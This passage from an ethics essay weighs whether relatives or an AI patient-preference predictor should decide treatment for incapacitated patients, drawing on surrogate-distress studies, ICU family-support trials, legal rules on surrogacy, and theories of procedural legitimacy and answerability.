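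How much of the decision the family needs to keep therefore depends on how much the patient left undecided. If a daughter only has to report that her mother always refused blood transfusions, she is no less loyal if a program finds that conviction in her mother's letters, as long as she can challenge a mistake. But if Ms. P had no settled view, someone has to make a judgment on her behalf and answer for it. If her children love her and are willing to make that judgment, they have a good claim to do so, and a more accurate predictor wouldn't weaken it.

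## Whether taking part helps families accept the decision

Suppose Ms. P's children decline dialysis and she dies. A year later, her eldest daughter says that the days in the hospital were the worst of her life, that she still wonders whether they chose correctly, and that she misses her mother constantly. We still don't know whether she has accepted the decision. Four things are easy to confuse here:

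- distress during the decision, such as fear and sleeplessness
- later doubt or guilt about whether the decision was right
- grief, which she would feel even if a court had decided
- acceptance, the ability to live with the decision afterwards, even for someone who disagreed with it

The son who favoured dialysis may have no doubt that the others were wrong, and yet accept the decision because they listened to him. His sister may have argued for stopping and then find that she can't accept the decision. A predictor could also improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. For example, if it spares the family two evenings of argument, everyone may feel less distress that week, but the son may never accept the result.

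### What deciding does to relatives

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues had too few studies to tell whether deciding helps or harms relatives. A systematic review by Wendler and Rid (2011) found 40 studies covering 2,854 surrogates, and most of the decisions concerned end-of-life care. In the quantitative studies, deciding was an emotional burden for at least a third of surrogates. The effects typically lasted months and sometimes years. Surrogates mostly mentioned stress, guilt over their decisions, and doubt about whether they had chosen correctly. Nine studies also found benefits for a few surrogates, such as satisfaction or a sense of having supported the patient.

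Wendler and Rid could not always separate the effect of making the decision from the effects of grief or of not knowing whether the patient would recover. Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of surrogates in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, compared with nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. But the patient usually dies after such a decision, so grief could explain much of the gap.

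A fairer comparison is between bereaved relatives who decided and bereaved relatives who didn't. *The trauma of surrogacy* (2011), a commentary on the review from the palliative-care blog Pallimed, reports that the few such comparisons gave mixed results, but the better ones found more post-traumatic stress among those who had decided. Even the better comparisons may mislead, because hospitals tend to turn to the relative closest to the patient, who might have suffered most anyway. Deciding seems especially hard on people who never wanted the role.

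Pallimed expresses reluctance to treat grief as a harm on a par with the burden of deciding, because grief comes with loving someone, while surrogacy is a recent arrangement that hospitals could organise differently. This seems right. If Ms. P's children grieve deeply, their grief isn't evidence that they decided badly or that someone else should have decided.

Strong regret is less common than distress. Andersen, Butler and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, asked 748 surrogates of intensive care patients how they felt, six months later, about their decisions on life support. On a regret scale from 0 to 100, 27% had no regret, 54% had mild regret (5 to 25), and 19% had moderate to strong regret (30 or more). Scores were about 10 points higher when the patient had died or was severely disabled. In a separate analysis that left out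 how patients fared, scores were about 6 points higher when doctors had limited life support before the patient died. Whether the patient had an advance directive made no clear difference.

Psychologists distinguish between regretting how one decided, what one chose, and how things turned out. Andersen and colleagues note that their scale hardly measures regret about how people decided. If the daughter mainly regrets that her mother died, a better prediction of what her mother wanted won't remove that regret.

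### Relief, or a test the family can fail

In the studies that Wendler and Rid reviewed, surrogates often said it had helped to know which treatment the patient would have wanted. In *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (2009), Braun, Naik and McCullough argue that this is because relatives who are sure of the patient's wishes feel that they are reporting a decision rather than making one.

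Braun and colleagues give the example of Mr. H, who has a fatal nerve disease and has said for years that he never wants to live on a ventilator. When he becomes delirious, his wife tells the doctor what he said. Another patient, Mrs. F, has advanced cancer and never discussed such treatment with her husband. After she has spent ten days on a ventilator, he has to choose between a tracheostomy and comfort care, and he asks the doctors to do everything while he comes to terms with losing her. Braun and colleagues think such requests can be a way of coping with an unwelcome decision and may not reflect a considered view about treatment.

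The **relief hypothesis** is that a predictor would put Mr. F in a position more like that of Mr. H's wife. If this is right, the predictor should help relatives most when they have no idea what the patient would want, and hardly at all when they already know.

A PPP might also help families judge how much risk a patient would accept. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people who felt they knew their partner's wishes still had doubts when deciding for them, and found it hard to judge how much risk their partner would take. One participant wondered whether treatment was worth trying with a one in five chance of a good recovery, or one in ten. A PPP built from scenarios with different odds is well suited to that question.

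However, Mr. H's wife can repeat what he told her, while Mr. F could only repeat a program's estimate of, say, a 70% chance that his wife would refuse. He would still have to decide whether that was enough. Some guilt is also unrelated to guessing the patient's wishes. In *Decision-Making Processes in Surrogates of Cancer Patients*, a study of eight people in Taiwan, one participant thought that none of it would have happened without a holiday abroad.

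The **burden hypothesis** is that a predictor would make deciding harder by turning the decision into a test the family can fail. Lindemann and Nelson raised this worry about the PPP. Without a predictor, Ms. P's children can wonder whether they guessed wrong, but nobody can show them a different answer. With one, there would be an answer on record, and if they went against it, they would have to live with having done so. This worry fits a finding from the review, mentioned by Pallimed, that surrogates felt more burdened when they thought a decision was in the patient's best interests but went against what the patient would have wanted.

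Several surrogates told Howard and colleagues that they would not use a PPP themselves because they were confident they knew the patient's wishes. One husband thought it might be "a good crutch" for people who had never discussed the matter. Howard and colleagues suspect that such confidence protects relatives from distress, although it is often misplaced. A correct prediction that contradicts a confident daughter may get her mother the right treatment but leave the daughter more distressed.

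Talking about a patient's wishes beforehand doesn't seem to make relatives' predictions more accurate, but earlier research cited in *Families' Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making* found that surrogates feel less conflicted when patients have shared their wishes. If relatives are helped by feeling that they know what the patient wanted, a prediction presented as certain could comfort them even when it is wrong.

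Each hypothesis may be true of different families. In the earlier example with independent errors, the family and the program disagreed in 372 cases out of 1,000. If agreement lowered a family's distress by 3 points on some scale and disagreement raised it by 5, average distress would fall by only about 0.02 points. A trial that reported only the average would show no effect, even though the prediction had affected every family.

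### Trials of talking with families

The closest evidence comes from trials that changed how intensive care staff talk with relatives. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 randomized trials with 2,777 surrogates. The interventions included family meetings, decision aids, ethics consultations and palliative care, which focuses on comfort and on what the patient hopes treatment will achieve.

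One early success was a 2007 trial by Lautrette and colleagues, which covered 126 patients expected to die within days in 22 French intensive care units. Staff invited half of the families to a planned end-of-life conference and gave them a leaflet about bereavement. Three months after the death, 45% of those relatives had symptoms related to post-traumatic stress, compared with 69% of those who received usual care, according to *Guiding intensive care physicians’ communication and behavior towards bereaved relatives*, the protocol for a later trial.

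Later trials were less encouraging. One ran in four American units between 2010 and 2014 and involved 365 relatives of 256 patients who had needed a ventilator for at least a week. Many of the families were therefore in much the same position as Ms. P's. All the families received a brochure and the unit's usual meetings. Researchers also offered half of them at least two meetings led by palliative-care specialists, who discussed the patient's prognosis and values and offered emotional support.

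The PARTNER trial enrolled 1,420 patients in five units in the Pittsburgh area. According to *Impact of a family support intervention on hospitalization costs and hospital readmissions*, the trial ran from 2012 to 2016 and had a stepped-wedge design, in which the units switched one after another from usual care to the family support programme. The units' own staff provided the support.

The table gives relatives' average scores. Those from the trial of palliative-care meetings were measured at three months, and PARTNER's distress scores at six months. Higher scores mean worse anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress, but better communication.

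| Trial and measure | Scale | Extra support | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative-care meetings: anxiety and depression | 0–42 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| Palliative-care meetings: post-traumatic stress | 0–88 | 25.9 | 21.3 |
| PARTNER: anxiety and depression | 0–42 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| PARTNER: post-traumatic stress | 0–88 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| PARTNER: quality of communication | 0–100 | 69.1 | 62.7 |

Relatives who were offered the palliative-care meetings had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, so the meetings may have done harm. The evidence is weak, because the difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 9 points. The researchers suggested that when a unit already informs families well, further talk about the prognosis may only upset them.

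PARTNER is better evidence on whether improving the process helps relatives, because the process clearly improved. Relatives rated communication higher, and patients who died spent an average of 4.4 days in intensive care instead of 6.8. Yet relatives were no less distressed six months later. Andersen and colleagues analysed regret scores from a successor trial, PARTNER 2, and found no significant difference between relatives who had received the support programme and those who had not.

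Recent trials have not changed this picture much. In the *Randomized Trial of the Four Supports Intervention for Surrogate Decision Makers* (2024), a specialist from outside the unit was in daily contact with relatives in six Pennsylvania units. The specialist helped them with their emotions, communication, the decision itself and, where relevant, anticipated grief. The researchers enrolled 444 surrogates and delivered 97% of the key elements as planned. At six months, they found no effect on anxiety and depression or on any other outcome they had specified in advance.

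In *Nurse-Led Family Support Intervention for Families of Critically Ill Patients*, Naef, Jeitziner and colleagues (2025) tested regular meetings between specially trained nurses and patients' relatives. The trial included 885 relatives in 16 Swiss intensive care units. Around the time the patient left the unit, relatives who had these meetings rated communication and the nurses' support higher than those who didn't. They were also slightly more satisfied with their involvement in decisions (79.9 out of 100, against 77.1). The researchers are still studying the effects on mental health, but they cite one earlier trial in which nurse-aided support reduced prolonged grief.

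Wang and colleagues found no benefit for surrogates' depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress across their 15 trials, which did not include PARTNER. They also found no improvement in the quality of communication or decision-making, so the trials can't show whether improving these would help surrogates.

It is hard to say why the French trial succeeded where others failed, because it was small and tested the conference and the leaflet together. Its doctors also expected the patients to die, so they may have given families less of a choice. That would fit Pallimed's view that the worst thing doctors do to relatives is to ask "What do you want us to do?" about a dying patient instead of recommending comfort care and taking responsibility for that recommendation. If Pallimed is right, some of the families' relief came from deciding less, which would count against the idea that taking part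 is what helps.

### What the trials leave open

In all these trials, families in both groups could take part in decisions. The researchers varied how much help relatives received. The mostly null results therefore suggest that adding structured conversations to ordinary care doesn't reliably reduce distress, but they don't show that a hospital could drop the ordinary conversations without harming anyone. In the palliative-care trial, families in both groups had about two meetings with the unit's staff, and a third or fourth may add little even if the first was essential.

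The trials also provide little evidence about how relatives deliberate with one another. For about seven in ten patients in the palliative-care trial, only one relative took part in the study. Researchers who interview only Ms. P's eldest daughter won't learn whether her brother has accepted the decision.

General scores for anxiety and depression don't measure acceptance either. A daughter who is depressed six months later may be grieving, doubting the decision or worrying about money. The Swiss questions about involvement come closer to measuring it, but someone can be satisfied with how the nurses involved her and still be unable to accept what the family decided.

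None of these interventions told relatives which treatment the patient would probably have chosen. The closest in Wang's collection is a web-based decision aid for families of patients on long-term ventilation, tested with 277 patients in five American hospitals. It estimated the patient's prognosis, set out the treatment options and helped relatives clarify the patient's values before a family meeting. Ms. P's children might learn from a prognosis that she has a one in five chance of living independently. They would still have to work out whether she would accept dialysis for that chance, and disagreeing with the estimate would not in itself mean going against her wishes.

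### The missing experiment

To test the relief and burden hypotheses, researchers would have to randomize families to deliberate with or without a prediction and follow them for months. A good design would have four steps:

1. Before the family meets, each relative privately records what the patient would choose, what the doctors should do, and how sure he or she is.
2. The program makes a prediction for every patient, but the researchers show it to only half of the families, chosen at random.
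3. All the families deliberate and decide as they normally would.
4. Interviewers who don't know which families saw a prediction speak to every relative soon after the decision and again after three, six and twelve months.

The researchers need a prediction for every patient because the effect of seeing it probably depends on whether it matches the family's view. They could then take all the families whose initial view differed from the prediction and compare those who saw it with those who didn't. They shouldn't sort families by their final decision, since the prediction may have changed some families' minds. The half who weren't shown the prediction would know that a sealed one existed, which might trouble them too, so the researchers would have to agree with them beforehand whether they could see it later.

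The interviewers should ask separately about distress, doubt, grief and acceptance. They might ask a son who lost the argument whether he can live with the decision, whether he thinks his siblings took him seriously, and whether he would be willing to decide with them again. The twelve-month interview matters because some studies have found that regret grows over time.

Such a trial would need to be large. Researchers treat 1.5 points as the smallest difference that matters on the scale for anxiety and depression, and scores in the palliative-care trial had a standard deviation of about 8. With one relative per family, the trial would need about 450 families in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or fewer if the analysis adjusted for relatives' distress at the start. If 37% of families disagree with the program, it would need about 2,400 families in total to detect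 the same difference among those who disagree. For comparison, PARTNER enrolled 1,420 patients, and *Protocol for a randomized trial of a scalable, interactive tool* describes a current trial of a digital support tool for families that is designed for 370.

This experiment would still not show whether taking part helps, because both groups would deliberate. Testing that would require leaving some families out of the decision. A hospital could hardly exclude relatives who have a legal right to decide, but it might be able to if patients had agreed to this while they were well. In principle, a trial could enroll the few patients who want doctors to follow a prediction even over their family's objections, but their families may be unusually willing to leave the decision to others.

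### Comfort as a reason to deliberate

If a trial showed that relatives who deliberate have less doubt later and find the decision easier to live with, hospitals would have a good reason to let them deliberate. This benefit would be a procedural value, but only an instrumental one, because deliberation would be worthwhile for the comfort it brought, and something else might bring the same comfort.

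Researchers are already testing other ways to help relatives cope. *Evaluation of a Tablet-Based Emotion Regulation Intervention for Surrogate Decision-Makers* reports a pilot of an app that helps relatives in intensive care manage their emotions. The EMPOWER trial, which TrialX's *A Clinical Trial of Interventions to Support Family Surrogates* lists as recruiting, compares a psychological intervention with supportive conversation. Its main outcomes are grief and post-traumatic stress, and regret is a secondary outcome. If psychological help gave Ms. P's children the same peace of mind as deliberating, they could accept that help and leave the decision to the program, and comfort would not be a reason for them to deliberate.

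Nobody has yet shown that such a substitute works, so deliberation might still be the best option available. But the trials haven't shown that deliberation comforts relatives either. A defense of family deliberation based only on its good for relatives relies on a benefit that researchers have hardly begun to measure, and deliberation may turn out to do many families more harm than good.

The relatives' comfort may also matter for the patient's sake. If Ms. P cared most about sparing her family, her children's distress counts even under a strict reading of substituted judgment, and a predictor that relieved it would help fulfill her wishes.

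Comfort can't be the only aim, however. Andersen and colleagues point out that less regret among surrogates doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, particularly from the patient's point of view. If only relatives' feelings mattered, a hospital could tell every family that the program agreed with them. With the figures used above, this would be a lie in 37% of cases, though it might well comfort the families. Most relatives would be appalled to find out, because they wanted to do right by the patient, not just to feel that they had.

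The son who favoured dialysis has a similar concern. Therapy might ease his anger, but it would not give him any more reason to accept what his siblings decided. He does have a reason if the decision was theirs to make together and they listened to him and answered his arguments, even if he never feels better.

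## Who has the right to decide, and why others should accept it

Suppose Ms. P's children agree to dialysis after all. Three weeks later she still hasn't woken, and the doctors ask whether to take her off the ventilator. Her eldest daughter and younger son want to stop. Her elder son thinks she would want more time, and the others have already waited ten days at his request. The ventilator must now stay on or come off, so at least one of them will have to live with a decision he or she thinks is wrong.

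If the ventilator is turned off, the elder son might complain that his mother would have wanted to stay on it, and that his sister and brother had no right to decide. The second complaint is about legitimacy, and it could be justified even if his siblings were right about what their mother would have wanted. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, a paper on democracy, treats legitimacy as the conditions a democratic decision must satisfy to be binding. A binding family decision requires fairly little of the person who lost the argument. The elder son may still think it wrong and say so, but he may not obstruct the nurses or try to move his mother to another hospital without telling his siblings.

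Whether a decision binds a man is separate from whether he can live with it. He might live with an illegitimate decision because he never learns that his sister forged the form appointing her as proxy, or he might never forgive her for a decision she had the right to make.

### What the law settles

Most legal systems have some rule for this dispute, but under different rules the same three opinions lead to different results.

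*Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support* explains that clinicians in the United States should turn to the person the patient appointed in an advance directive. If Ms. P had appointed her daughter, the ventilator would come off. If she had appointed nobody, her children would usually share the role. Under the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 1993, a model law for American states, doctors then follow the majority of the adult children who have given their views, so the ventilator would again come off. But if a fourth child sided with the elder son, the tie would disqualify all four from deciding.

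Korean law typically requires relatives of the same rank to agree, according to *When advance directives clash with family consent*, so the elder son could keep the ventilator on by himself. China's Civil Code gives close relatives authority after the patient but doesn't rank them, and *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent* argues for a ranking because disputes among relatives can delay treatment. In England, none of the children would have the final say unless their mother had formally appointed them. Otherwise, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, doctors would consult them and then act in her best interests, and a court could settle any dispute.

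None of these rules gives the decision to whichever child understands Ms. P best. A cousin can't take priority over a spouse or child by scoring higher on a set of hypothetical scenarios, even if lawmakers had accuracy in mind when they ranked spouses and children first. So the elder son can't overrule the majority by showing that he usually predicts his mother's choices better than his sister does. Likewise, a program doesn't gain the authority to decide just by being more accurate than all three children.

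But citing the law doesn't give him a reason to respect it. Lawmakers could have chosen a different rule, and perhaps they should have.

### A cake, a trial and a lottery

The philosopher John Rawls classified procedures by whether a right result exists independently of the procedure and whether the procedure is sure to reach it. *Procedural justice* (2014), an entry in a lexicon of his work, gives his examples.

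| Kind of procedural justice | Is there an independent right result? | Does the procedure guarantee a just result? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | One person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece |
| Imperfect | Yes | No | A criminal trial |
| Pure | No | Yes, because a fair procedure makes the result just | A lottery |

If Ms. P had a settled view about long-term ventilation, deciding for her is like a trial in that there is a right answer, which her children may miss even if they do everything properly. A perfect procedure would be to wake her and ask. Howard and colleagues quote a classic text that tells surrogates to imagine that the patient "miraculously were to awaken for a few moments". Since nobody can wake her, families and programs are both imperfect ways of finding out what she would say, and it makes sense to compare their error rates. Her family should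 welcome a program that helps them make fewer mistakes, just as a court should welcome a forensic test that helps it convict fewer innocent people.

The comparison with a trial assumes that everyone is trying to answer the same question. Moore and colleagues report Brudney's view that in many common situations, asking what the patient would choose may not lead to the morally correct decision. The elder son might accept that his mother would have refused further treatment and still think it wrong to stop. He and his sister would then be like jurors who disagree about what counts as a crime, and a better forensic test wouldn't settle their dispute.

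Some family decisions are more like a lottery, where the outcome is right because of how it was reached. If Ms. P asked her children to use their own judgment, then within limits the right decision is whatever they honestly decide. The same may be true if she never had a settled view and her interests don't clearly favour either option. Some decisions would still be wrong. The children may not stop treatment to inherit sooner, or keep her in pain because they can't face her death. Once they have ruled out such options, there may be no further fact about which choice is correct.

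This matters for the equal-accuracy test, because in a pure case people have to carry out the procedure. If a computer could predict which ticket a lottery would draw, and the organisers skipped the draw and paid that ticket's owner, the same person would get the money, but the other players could fairly say that nobody had won yet. Likewise, if the right decision is whatever Ms. P's children decide, a program that correctly predicts their decision hasn't made it for them. In a trial-like case, the same correct prediction would give the doctors what they were looking for.

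### Why not toss a coin?

Fairness alone may not give the elder son a strong reason to accept the vote, even if his siblings point out that each of them counted equally. Estlund (1997) makes a similar argument about democracy in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, and it carries over easily to families. Tossing a coin between two options is also fair, and in his words, "Nothing could be fairer." If fairness were the only source of legitimacy, governments could toss coins instead of holding votes, and Estlund thinks citizens would have no strong moral reason to obey the results.

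Estlund argues that even if a fair procedure must include discussion, people could discuss the question first and then toss a coin between the options that somebody still supports. This gives everyone a chance to speak, and an option with few supporters is as likely to win as any other. They could also pick one person at random to decide, a method he calls "Queen for a Day".

To see what fairness leaves out, suppose Ms. P's three children talk, and each then has an independent 70% chance of being right about what she would choose.

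| Procedure | Chance of matching Ms. P's choice |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% |
| Talk, then toss a coin between the options somebody supports | 66% |
| Talk, then let one child, picked at random, decide | 70% |
| Talk, then vote | 78% |

All four procedures treat the children equally. Voting would help real siblings less than it does here, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Most people would still be horrified to see them decide by tossing a coin. The obvious explanation is that a coin toss ignores what the children know about their mother.

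Estlund concludes that legitimacy depends partly on accuracy. In his view, a democratic decision binds even those who rightly think it mistaken if the procedure was fair and every reasonable citizen can accept the grounds for thinking that the procedure is more accurate than chance and the most accurate one available. For example, the verdict in a properly run trial stands even if the jury was wrong about the defendant.

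This argument could undermine the case for family deliberation. If talking and voting are better than a coin flip only because they are more accurate, then a program that is right 78% of the time is just as good, and one that is right 85% of the time is better. The coin example shows that a decision procedure needs more than fairness, but not that it needs deliberation.

But Estlund doesn't think that whoever knows best should rule. He rejects Rousseau's view that a citizen who loses a vote should conclude that he was mistaken. To illustrate why, he imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each bearing a moral statement on which you have no strong opinion. You know that 999 of the statements are true. You draw the statement that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund thinks you could consistently grant that the statement is almost certainly true and still decline to share that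 judgment, because the practice still doesn't seem permissible to you. He concedes that this attitude makes sense for moral judgments but apparently not for factual ones.

The elder son and his siblings disagree about two questions. Whether his mother would have refused to go on is roughly a factual question, and if a very reliable program predicts that she would have, he should become less sure of himself. Whether they should therefore stop is a moral question, and he doesn't have to defer to a program or to his sister on that. So Estlund's cards don't justify ignoring a good prediction, but they do show why it can't end the argument.

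Estlund also worries that people will reasonably disagree about who counts as a moral expert. A similar problem applies to predictors. Researchers can measure how often a predictor matches the choices people state in advance, but reasonable people disagree about whether a patient's care should follow those choices, her deeper values or her present interests.

### Reasons, voice and answerability

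One can argue in several ways that deliberation offers something besides accuracy that a coin flip doesn't. Biale and Liveriero, in *A multidimensional account of democratic legitimacy*, derive its value from the exchange of reasons rather than the quality of the results. For example, when the daughter reminds her brother how their mother hated being helpless after a hip operation, she gives him a reason, which a coin flip couldn't do.

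Estlund's reply to views of this kind is that if a procedure is valuable because the better reasons tend to win, those reasons must be better by some standard outside the procedure, so its value again depends on accuracy. This seems right about which reasons win, but the daughter's reason is useful to her brother even when it fails to persuade him, because it shows him that she is thinking about their mother and not about the cost of a nursing home. However, a program might also find the story of the hip operation in an old e-mail and print it. The exchange of reasons clearly distinguishes families from coin flips and from programs that return only "73%". The distinction is less clear for a program that explains itself, although the son can't ask that program whether it has a motive of its own.

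Another reply appeals to the value of having a voice in decisions. Lafont, in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, explains that under the ideal of self-rule, laws must be both good for the people and made by them. This is a powerful objection to replacing elections with an accurate forecast of what is good for everyone. It is weaker at a bedside, because Ms. P, the person subject to the decision, can't take part. Self-rule gives her a claim to have others follow her directive or respect her choice of surrogate. The decision will also affect her children, but it governs only her body.

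The elder son still has a claim to be heard by his siblings. If the law gives all three of them the role of deciding, the other two wrong him by settling the matter while he is asleep at the hospital. This is a reason for people who share authority to consult each other, but it doesn't explain why they should have that authority instead of a program.

A better reason to accept a relative's decision is that others can hold her to account for it. The elder son can ask his sister to justify the decision, and if she hid a letter in which their mother begged for more time, he can go to court. He can't hold a coin or a program to account, though he can ask the hospital who chose the program, what data it used and how often it is wrong.

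These questions are worth asking only if the person answering could have decided otherwise. A doctor who must follow the program can explain the hospital's policy to him, but she can't reconsider his mother's case. If she may depart from the prediction, she can properly answer for following it. So answerability is a good argument against decisive use and for leaving a person in charge, though the English rule shows that person doesn't have to be a relative.

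### Being heard and feeling heard

Whether the elder son should accept the result is a philosophical question. Psychologists have studied whether people like him do accept such results, mostly with small disputes in laboratories.

The classic work is Thibaut and Walker's *Procedural Justice* (1975). In one of their group's experiments, researchers accused students of spying on the other side during a business game. In the trial that followed, some students had a lawyer who presented their case, while for others a single investigator presented the evidence for both sides. Students with their own lawyer were more satisfied with the trial, whether they were found guilty or innocent. Thibaut and Walker thought people want control over the evidence mainly because it gives them some influence over the result.

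Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, showed that people don't value having a say only because it might change the decision. They set participants a work target. Some participants could give their opinion before the researchers decided on the target, some only after hearing that it was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand found the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still found it fairer than those who had no say did.

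A charitable reading of this result is that listening shows people respect, which they value for its own sake. But the result also means that a hospital could make the elder son feel heard by letting him talk for an hour after it had scheduled the withdrawal. MacCoun (2005) warned in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* that procedures that seem fair can keep people content with decisions that serve them badly. Relatives' reports that they felt heard are some evidence of their state of mind, but very little evidence that anyone considered what they said.

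Being heard might do less to reconcile relatives who lost the argument when the family has an AI prediction. *How Do I Judge My Outcome When I Do Not Know the Outcome of Others?* (Van den Bos et al., 1997) found that people rely on the fairness of the procedure mainly when they have nothing to compare their result with. Families at a bedside are usually in that position because nobody can tell them whether they chose correctly, but a prediction would give them something to compare their decision with.

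Strong moral convictions weaken the effect too. *Understanding Judgments of Fairness in a Real-World Political Context* (Skitka and Mullen, 2002) surveyed Americans before and after federal agents seized Elián González, a Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami wanted to keep him in the country. People's moral convictions about where he belonged were a better predictor of whether they accepted the outcome than their earlier views of how fair the authorities' procedures were. If the elder son believes that switching off a ventilator is killing, his siblings' patience may do little to help him accept that decision. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) likewise found, in experiments on public decisions, that getting the result they wanted affected people's acceptance far more than the procedure did.

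This research makes it plausible that the elder son would more readily accept a decision he opposed if the others listened to him first. We can't tell from it how much difference listening would make, because the death of a mother is far more serious than a loss in a business game. Researchers have also tested whether people find AI decision-makers fair, but mostly for decisions usually made by judges and officials rather than families.

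### What surrogates and doctors say

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 surrogates from four American hospitals, each of whom had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the past three years. The interviewer described a PPP and asked what they would think of it if it made surrogates more accurate. Of the 26, 21 supported it moderately or strongly. One woman called it a "roadmap" that would give her a starting point without making the decision for her. Of the five who didn't support it, two thought surrogates should choose what is medically best, and another distrusted algorithms because they might discriminate.

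Supporters and critics largely agreed about authority, with 24 of the 26 saying that the surrogate should decide whether to use the PPP at all. One enthusiast objected to making it compulsory because that would "computerize the decision". Five participants feared that someone might use a PPP to deny patients expensive care, and several thought surrogates needed control over it for that reason. More than half of the participants were African American, and Howard and colleagues cite research in which African Americans were more likely to suspect health systems of limiting their treatment. Someone with that suspicion can protect the patient by insisting on the final say.

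Howard and colleagues see a fundamental disagreement between patients, who tend to care most about getting the treatment they want, and surrogates, who want to choose how to decide. The gap may be narrower, since most patients in the Washington survey also wanted their family to have the last word. The real disagreement may be over whether a surrogate can refuse to look at a prediction that the patient wanted her to see. Howard and colleagues sensibly suggest that patients raise this in advance, and consider appointing someone else if they can't agree.

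The sample is small, and clinicians chose whom to approach. The interviews also don't show that surrogates have the authority they claim, since people who hold power often think they should keep it. But the participants argued that they should decide because they carry the responsibility. This supports their claim only to the extent that responsibility for a decision gives someone the right to make it.

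German doctors were more hesitant about the technology. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists. The doctors read about a program that would use data from medical records to predict an incapacitated patient's preferences and assist doctors or relatives. In answer to an open question about risks, 146 mentioned the dehumanisation of decisions, 55 doctors relying on the program too much, and 46 wrong predictions. Among the benefits, 122 mentioned speed and 88 objectivity.

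The figure for dehumanisation may be weaker support than it looks for the view that something besides accuracy matters. In the typical answers that Benzinger and colleagues print under this heading, respondents complain that a decision based on demographic data isn't individual, and that statistical programs may capture only the middle of the curve. These are largely worries about accuracy for unusual patients, and a better program might resolve them.

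One doctor valued ethics case reviews because the team and the relatives step back from time and money pressures and ask whether what they are doing is good and whether the patient even wants it. Another feared that people would assume the program was responsible and stop thinking for themselves. But participants rarely raised responsibility or liability, whereas Benzinger and colleagues note that the literature on clinical decision support software discusses both thoroughly. Many more participants cared about being able to follow the program's reasoning, and over 70% fully agreed that they would want to retrace its steps.

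### Who is responsible when a program decides

Surrogates have to make decisions with enormous consequences, and they are often poorly equipped to do so. *Conflict in intensive care units* cites a study in which 19% of surrogates had a poor understanding of intensive care and nearly half knew little about the patient's own care.

The law doesn't usually punish surrogates for being wrong about what the patient would choose. Under the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, a surrogate who decides in good faith isn't liable for the decision. In Australia, according to *Culture, ethics and clinical practice for intensivists managing end of life care*, most current laws require the surrogate to make the decision she genuinely believes the patient would make, even if it might not be in the patient's best interests. Ms. P's daughter could meet that requirement and still be mistaken. She would violate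 it if she knew her mother would refuse treatment and kept her alive anyway because she couldn't bear to lose her.

A surrogate's main legal duty is to decide honestly and by the right standard. Courts enforce this duty by examining what she did and, if necessary, replacing her. Where relatives have legal authority, her consent also normally makes it lawful for doctors to start a treatment outside an emergency.

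If a program decided, nobody would have given consent, and a court couldn't ask whether the program had acted in good faith. *When advance directives clash with family consent* proposes that, in China and Korea, each patient's record show who had the authority to decide and which clinician signed the order. If a program were in charge, the record would not name a person as having that authority.

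Lawmakers could fill these gaps by authorising doctors to act on predictions and making the hospital responsible for the results, much as English doctors already decide for patients without an appointed surrogate. But this would give authority to the hospital rather than the program. The hospital buys the program, decides how certain a prediction must be before doctors act on it, and may need the patient's bed. *Incompletely Theorized Agreement and Accommodated Disagreement in the Surrogate Wars* argues that when surrogates' and clinicians' values differ too much for argument to resolve a conflict, probably only power can, and clinicians have more of it. Treating predictions as decisive would add to that imbalance, which gives surrogates good reason to fear that a PPP would be used to deny people expensive care, as some did.

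### Authority on conditions

In *Keeping the humans in the loop*, Cordeiro and Kirjanenko (2025) defend human surrogates with the case of Stephan, a middle-aged immigrant with sepsis from a diabetic foot ulcer. He is too confused to decide about his treatment. His doctor, Marta, is considering an amputation and whether to use a P4 trained on his e-mails and posts. After his diagnosis seventeen years ago, Stephan wrote online that he would rather be dead than blind or immobile. Five years ago he stopped communicating online and began to confide in his support worker, Emily, who told him about advances in prosthetics. Two years ago his first grandchild was born, and he found new joy in life.

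A P4 trained on the old posts might well predict that he would refuse the amputation, and Emily would know the prediction was wrong. This objection is about accuracy, and a program with newer data could overcome it. According to Earp and colleagues, Cordeiro and Kirjanenko also argue that doctors may become more paternalistic if they rely on a P4 and leave out the people close to the patient. Marta would be using her program to decide for Stephan, with nobody in the room to contradict her. Cordeiro and Kirjanenko want the conversation to include family, close friends and support workers.

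This second argument would apply even to an accurate program, because it concerns who can challenge the doctor. But it doesn't show that relatives should have the final say. Emily may be the best person to speak for Stephan, yet a law that ranks relatives may give her no authority. Marta could also invite everyone to object and then make the decision herself. Earp and colleagues accept much of the argument and want hospital policies to keep the medical team and the family responsible for treatment decisions, whatever the P4 predicts.

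A defender of predictors can reply that relatives never had an unconditional right to decide. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that in many parts of the world relatives are not allowed to simply do what they think best, because their role is to carry out the patient's wishes. If following a program's predictions would carry out those wishes more reliably, the reason for the relatives' authority seems to disappear.

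The daughter's authority is conditional, but she loses it only if she breaks the conditions, and predicting the patient's choice less accurately than a program doesn't break them. An executor, similarly, has authority only to carry out a will. A court can remove her for stealing from the estate, but not because a neighbour would have sold the furniture at a better price. If being less accurate were a breach, the daughter's authority would last only until someone released a better program.

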